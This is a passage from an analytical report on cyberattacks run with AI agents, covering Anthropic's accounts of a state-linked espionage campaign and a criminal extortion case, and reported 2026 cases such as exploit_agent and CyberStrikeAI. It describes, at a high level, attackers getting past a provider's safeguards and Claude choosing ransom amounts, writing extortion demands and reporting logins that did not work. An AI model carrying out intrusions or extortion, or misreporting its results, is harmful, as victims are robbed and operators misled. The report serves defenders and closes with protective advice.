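The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. It focused its own development on integration, so that the AI could operate many tools and resume an attack over several days without a person having to reconstruct its progress. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

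Anthropic infers from the use of common tools that similar attacks could spread quickly, including to less experienced groups. Klein's remark about the framework suggests otherwise, since an inexperienced group would struggle to build one. Both could be right if a skilled developer builds a framework once and others copy or buy it. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* notes that packages connecting AI agents to more than 150 security tools already exist but still require a lot of human intervention and expertise.

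Better models may lower this barrier too, since a simple loop was enough to complete AISI's range The Last Ones.

### How long the campaign went unnoticed

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. One of its automated systems raised an alarm, and people then investigated. The operators had spread the work over many accounts and hidden where their connections came from, but Anthropic writes that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This supports the argument that a long operation gives a provider more chances to notice misuse, although the group still had time to break into several organisations.

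Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to use their own model, where Anthropic couldn't see them. She suggested that they had wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that they probably chose Claude for its skill at coding and at working as an agent. Saade's theory has little support apart from the odd choice of model, and the operators' efforts to hide count against it.

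### The extortion case of August 2025

Klein told CyberScoop that attackers gave Claude a larger role in their work over the course of 2025. In March, they were copying text back and forth between a chatbot and their own tools, which is close to single-shot prompting. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, GTG-1002 had Claude carry out most of an operation.

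Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion case that came between these stages. A criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid.

| | Extortion case | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state |
| Targets | Potentially at least 17 organisations in a month | Roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions |
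| Choice of targets | Whichever organisations looked vulnerable in a broad search | Organisations that the operators selected |
| Human role | Directing the work as it went on | Choosing targets and approving a few major steps |
| Decisions left to the AI | How to get in, what to steal and how much money to demand | How to carry out each phase and which data had value |
| Custom work | Malware altered to avoid detection | A framework that connected common tools |

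The criminal's victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude analysed their financial records to suggest a ransom and wrote the demands, which mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

In November, Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation from the extortion case, where it said people had remained "very much in the loop". But in August it had written that the AI made both strategic and tactical decisions in the extortion case. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Klein said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

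The two descriptions may be compatible. The criminal seems to have intervened more often, but he let the AI make decisions that a spy agency would keep for itself, such as what to demand from a victim. How often people intervene and which decisions they hand over are separate aspects of autonomy, and the espionage campaign was clearly more autonomous only in that people intervened less often.

The criminal may also have reached more victims than the state-backed group, without building an orchestrator. This does not mean that his method was better, because he could abandon a difficult target for an easier one, whereas GTG-1002 was targeting particular organisations. The two cases fit the theoretical prediction that agents help most when the attacker will accept any victim.

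### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let defenders look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist who complained that little of the report was verifiable. The article contrasts the report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which published indicators for a group it believed was using language models.

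Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations protect themselves, but does not let the public check the account. Indicators could confirm that an intruder had entered a network, but they would not settle the main dispute, which is whether a person or an AI chose each step.

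For that, outsiders would need the kind of evidence Easterly asked for, including examples of the prompts and code, the failures, and how often people intervened. Anthropic would have good reason to withhold the prompts, since other attackers could copy them, but it could publish counts of failures and interventions with much less risk.

Other critics pointed to Anthropic's interests. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. At the December hearing, Anthropic's Graham did use the case to argue for government testing of models and for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta published open models.

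A company's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't prove that the evidence is false. The report also includes facts that an advertisement would leave out, namely that attackers got past Anthropic's safeguards and broke into real organisations before Anthropic stopped them, and that its model made things up.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the claims. According to heise online, he asked why models would give attackers 90% of what they wanted when other users got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Part of the answer is that Claude also hallucinated for the attackers, and most of the intrusions failed. An attacker who can try 30 targets can tolerate an unreliable agent better than a customer who needs one job done properly.

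Some later writers say the campaign settled the question. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), for example, states that the language model is now "the attacker, supervised", but it bases its account of the campaign on Anthropic's report. That report is good evidence that a group used an agent across the stages of real intrusions, but much weaker evidence for the exact share of the work the agent did.

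### The MITRE record

MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. The entry lists 26 techniques and variants, from scanning networks to using stolen accounts, and describes the attacker as a likely China-linked espionage group. It makes the case easier to compare with others, but it cites Anthropic's report as the source for the techniques and so adds no new evidence that the events took place.

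Anthropic later published a few more details in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which counted 30 techniques in the campaign, including some that are missing from MITRE's entry. The paper also says that the group compromised critical infrastructure targets as well as government ones. The original report did not call any of the victims critical infrastructure, but the term may be a new label for some of the companies already mentioned.

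Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other attackers whose accounts Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers, yet it received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. The researchers attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning that the group linked techniques so the AI could carry them out in sequence. As of June 2026, ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration.

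A count of techniques misses how they fit together, but the risk score cannot show how much orchestration contributed, because it also depends on who the attacker is and how much harm the attack did or could do. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would score highly on both, even if people had run every step by hand.

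## Attacks observed in 2026

Nearly everything public about the espionage campaign of September 2025 comes from one company. In 2026 many more organisations reported attacks by AI agents, and they had access to different kinds of evidence. An AI provider can read what its customers ask a model to do. Anthropic, for example, based its survey of attackers' techniques on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after an intrusion, can examine the affected computers but rarely see the prompts. Government agencies depend largely on what victims report. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from attackers who left their servers open on the internet, exposing their tools, target lists and logs.

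Google's Threat Intelligence Group combines several of these views, drawing on misuse of Google's Gemini model, investigations by its incident response unit Mandiant, and the group's own research. In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers mostly used language models as other people do, to look things up and fix problems. One suspected Chinese group had gone further and used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents mapped the targets and tested possible weaknesses with little supervision. Those are early stages of an intrusion, and by the autumn investigators were finding agents in the later stages too.

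### Thousands of logins in under six hours

Mandiant investigated an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which agents collected thousands of login details in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up a team of agents using a coding chatbot and instructions prepared in advance. The agents scanned for and collected logins, fixed their own errors and changed the network addresses they used, all without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

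News reports differ on where the AI's part began. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the agents with the break-in as well and includes it in the six hours. SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider attribute the break-in to the attacker, and CyberInsider applies the six hours to building and launching the theft. If they are right, a person gained access before the agents started, and the case would be good evidence that agents can speed up the later stages but no evidence that they could have broken in.

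According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous end-to-end attack as of September, and the agents worked under human direction.

Only some of the thousands of stolen logins could help attackers break in elsewhere, because others will be out of date or open nothing of value. A count taken from an agent's own records could also be too high, since Claude reported logins that did not work in the 2025 espionage campaign.

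### exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google reported that an attacker had automated the use of security patches to find and exploit the flaws they fix. The code changes in a patch reveal where the flaw was, and an attacker who works this out quickly can break into systems where the patch has not yet been installed. Skilled people have long done this by hand.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. Investigators found it on an exposed server, connected to several leading language models and to others that ran locally, where no AI provider could monitor them. The system continuously compares the code of popular web software before and after each patch. When it finds a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching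 for unknown flaws, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to examine.

The server also held data taken from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, which suggests the author's language but not who they worked for. Google did not name a group or a state.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google's analysts believe AI ran the whole attack, with no human involved at any stage. The sentence he quotes from Google's report makes the narrower claim that attackers have, for the first time, managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without human supervision.

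Discovery and exploitation take an intruder from a published patch to first access. A full intrusion also includes later steps, such as lateral movement and data theft. Google's sentence is evidence of automation only for the first part. The attacker got further on some targets, since he had their data. The server held scripts for exploring a victim's internal systems, guessing passwords and keeping control of a compromised website, including one that removed rival attackers' tools. Either a person or an agent could have started these scripts, and neither Riley nor Otto reports that exploit_agent ran them or chose what to steal.

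This distinction matters less for a simple website than for a company network. If the exploit reaches the machine that holds the data, the intruder does not need to move laterally, and automating the break-in nearly automates the whole attack. An intruder who wants files from deep inside a large organisation still has to complete most of the stages after breaking in.

Even the automated part leaves the AI fairly little to decide. As Riley and Otto describe it, the system always compares, infers, drafts and runs, in that order. This makes the whole system look more like a workflow than an agent, although Otto writes that it links several agents. The fixed order is not a weakness here, because running the exploit gives the system an outside check on whether it worked. A loop should help an attacker most when such a check is available.

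Otto also reports an episode that shows why that check matters. After a vendor fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Anyone can ask a model for an exploit, but someone who gets a broken one has to notice the fault and fix it.

### From a patch to an intrusion in days

exploit_agent matters mainly because it shortens the time that defenders have to install a patch. Riley gives an example of how short that time has become. In late August attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in a business product. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign tracked by the security company GreyNoise hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise believes that the attackers also relied on language models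 to build their exploits. In one network, they went from a first foothold to an administrator's control of the whole system within minutes.

Before language models existed, capable attackers could already exploit new flaws within days, so the timing alone does not show what AI contributed. More attackers may now be able to do this. The other cases in Google's November report involve less automation than exploit_agent. One attacker used an agent framework during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified framework between late August and early October to scan a wide range of Asian organisations for weaknesses. According to Riley, the frameworks automated individual steps in both cases.

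### Three attackers in Japan, three uses of AI

Attackers who targeted Japanese organisations gave AI very different amounts of work. TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises the findings. Nothing suggests that the same operator ran all three servers.

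The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that divides the work among 44 agents. The platform covered every stage from reconnaissance to data theft and wrote reports at the end. Within a short period in October, it tested weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. The reports on each organisation all had the same format and an index of evidence. TrendAI took this as a sign that the platform had written them, because a person's notes would have been less uniform.

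As described, CyberStrikeAI automates more stages than exploit_agent does. If "fully automated" refers to the range of stages, the term fits CyberStrikeAI better. But the 19 organisations are those where the platform tested weaknesses, a step that comes before any theft, so the case is strong evidence of scale but weaker evidence of harm.

The second attacker directed the operation himself and used a language model to plan faster and build tools. Over 24 days in August and September, he broke into a server that still had its default login and stole land records, business records, passwords and email. He also targeted AI services, apparently to get large amounts of cheap computing for his own models. The third attacker, an experienced operator, ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to write tools and scripts.

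The clearest theft of the three was therefore in the case that a person led. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and the attacker with 44 agents may have been at an earlier stage when TrendAI looked. But the cases do show that the amount of autonomy is a poor guide to the amount of damage. TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, while "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

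In early 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research arm, discovered a criminal group that also falls between the extremes. The group used AI-generated instructions and scripts for several stages of its attacks on web servers. Its tools included PentestGPT, whose original 2023 version needed a person to carry out every step. Talos judged that such help lets attackers work on a larger scale with less expertise.

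### Swiss and Italian victims

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported the country's first confirmed cyberattacks involving AI agents. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes frameworks whose agents search for weaknesses, pick tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. The agents got in through default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws in internet-connected software. When a defence stopped one method, they could switch to another.

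Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said in a broadcast interview that there had been five attacks, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded. None caused a major disruption. The agency has not named the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

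The original notice stated that every attack known at the time had succeeded. The Hacker News found no explanation for the change. Perhaps the failed attack came to light between the notice and the interview.

It is also unclear how much people directed these attacks. The agency wrote that the attackers had acted "with the assistance of an AI agent", which could mean anything from a platform running unattended to a person using an agent for a single stage. Schütz stressed that the attackers had got in by ordinary means. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw.

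Italy's national incident response team directly observed faster, larger attacks in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News. The agents ran in parallel without human input, changed their approach within seconds, and combined software flaws with configuration mistakes and stolen logins. Of the official accounts, this one comes closest to describing an agent that connects the stages of an attack by itself.

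Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) on the same day as the Swiss notice. The report describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of computer system. The automated work included reconnaissance, collecting logins and lateral movement. The agents used standard tools but left distinct traces that defenders can look for.

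The main cases differ in almost every respect that matters for judging risk:

| Case | How investigators saw it | What people did | Reported speed | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of logins | Investigation at the victim | Set up the agents and probably broke in first | Under six hours | Thousands of logins collected |
| exploit_agent | Attacker's open server | Built and configured the system | Starts work when a patch appears | Data from French websites on the server |
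| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Attacker's open server | Ran the platform | A short period in October | Weaknesses tested at 19 or more organisations |
| Human-led attack in Japan | Attacker's open server | Directed the operation | 24 days | Records, logins and email stolen |
| Swiss cases | Reports from victims | Unclear | A fraction of a person's time | Four of five attacks succeeded |
| Italian cases | Direct observation by the national team | No input while the agents ran | A few hours | A large number of systems broken into |

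The two durations are not comparable because six hours covers one stage or a few, depending on which account is right, while 24 days covers a whole campaign, including pauses. An agent that finishes its part within hours may save an attacker very little time overall if a person then spends three weeks deciding what to do with the results.

### How common such attacks are

The UK's NCSC said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving agent frameworks, mostly tools that security testers built for their own work. Attackers run these tools on cheap open models or buy model access from illegal resellers. Some of the attacks interrupted online services, and others gave the attacker a foothold for further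 work by agents.

Martin's report does not quantify the rise, and part of it may be due to better recognition of these attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had raised that possibility in February. At the end of October, Google and Mandiant published advice on one widely used framework and related ones in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). This advice may have helped investigators identify attacks they would previously have recorded as ordinary.

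Other counts measure related things:

- Google recorded 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August, Otto reports, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025.
- The Swiss agency found that the number of AI attack tools available online had nearly doubled since October.

The first count doesn't show who or what found the flaws, and it excludes attacks like those of exploit_agent, which works from flaws a vendor has already fixed. The second count measures the number of tools, and most attackers need only one.

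According to the British centre, the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no ability he could not already have obtained. Yet the centre also wrote that the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if the uplift comes from reducing the effort an attack takes. Compared with a person, an agent works faster, searches more thoroughly, learns immediately from failure and costs little to run at scale.

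The evidence from 2026 fits the prediction that agents would supply the persistence most attackers lacked. It gives less support to the fear that they would produce new kinds of attack. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly said that attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations previously tolerated.

The centre believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Its post, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is in effect an argument for doing the basics sooner. The Swiss agency's advice is similar:

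- Connect as few systems as possible to the internet.
- Require a second proof of identity, or a passkey, for every internal service that people can reach from outside.
- Give each account the fewest rights it needs.
- Install critical patches on exposed systems within 24 hours.

These measures would also have stopped much of what attackers did ten years ago, and many organisations did not take them then. Agents make delay more dangerous. The British centre notes that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Even an organisation that patches just within the 24-hour limit could be too late, because researchers using language models needed no more than a day to turn August's disclosure into working exploits.

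David Chismon, who co-wrote the British post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. If he is right, the advice to do the basics will remain sound for some time, but organisations that are slow to follow it will suffer more than before.

### Stealth traded for speed

Google and the British centre agree that these attacks are noisy. Riley reports that agents running without restrictions leave an obvious trail, which for now makes the frameworks easier to detect. The persistence that makes the agents effective is probably also what makes them noisy, because it produces many failed attempts. Otto describes this as trading stealth for speed.

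The Italian team found that each single action looks like normal traffic, which seems to contradict this. Both observations can be true if the noise is in the pattern of actions. For example, thousands of login attempts in an hour from an unusual place stand out even if each attempt looks normal. The team therefore advises defenders to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order actions occur.

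Noisy attacks are easier to stop only if the organisation notices them in time to respond. The noise does not help a small company without a security team, or one that learns of the attack the next morning. In the Swiss and Italian cases, the agents broke in despite the noise they made.

The noise may also be temporary. The British centre warns that future frameworks could prioritise stealth. Developers have had little reason to do this so far, because authorised testers have the network owner's permission and don't need to avoid detection. Progress may be slow, though, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor in Irregular's tests.

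Automated attacks may also seem noisy because the noisy ones are the ones investigators find. Nobody has a sample of quiet attacks to compare them with.

### What the reports leave out

The most serious gap is in success rates. The five Swiss attacks, four of which succeeded, are only those that somebody noticed, attributed to an AI agent and reported, so they don't establish a success rate of 80%. If agents had tried 2,000 Swiss organisations and 1,995 had kept them out without noticing anything unusual, the agency would have received the same five reports, but the true rate would be 0.2%. CyberInsider mentions a target list of roughly 170,000 web addresses for the group that Talos discovered, which gives an idea of how many attempts can lie behind a few known victims. Successful attacks also go uncounted, because some victims never discover an intrusion and others prefer not to report it.

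Only controlled tests such as AISI's give a proper rate, because the evaluators know about every run, including those that fail.

A second gap is attacks that leave no sign of AI. Investigators usually infer its use from traces left behind. In May, Google had high confidence that a criminal group had used a model to develop an exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Without those details, the exploit could have been mistaken for a person's work. A victim's records show what an intruder did, but seldom whether a person, a script or a model decided on it. Investigators who expect AI can also mistake ordinary scanning software for it, because that software is also fast and runs without breaks.

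Investigators' knowledge also depends heavily on attackers' mistakes. exploit_agent, the three cases in Japan and the Talos group all came to light, wholly or partly, through servers that their operators had left open. Careful attackers don't leave servers open, so this evidence can't show whether they use agents more skilfully than careless attackers do, or distrust agents and use them less.

Finally, several of the main sources sell protection against the attacks they describe. On the day of its November report, Google also published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which presents the threat together with a Google security product that uses Gemini. Unit 42's article lists more than a dozen related products and services from its parent company. These commercial interests are more likely to affect the emphasis than the facts. A company has little to gain from inventing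 a server that others could ask about, but it attracts more customers by writing "the first" or "the era of" than "another step", and cases in which an agent failed are less useful for selling protection.

Reports of fast, cheap attacks on familiar weaknesses are the best supported, because they come independently from the British, Swiss and Italian agencies, which have no product to sell. The claim that AI has run a whole intrusion by itself has weaker support. It rests mainly on Google's account of exploit_agent, which describes nothing beyond exploitation, and on a few sentences from the Italian agency.
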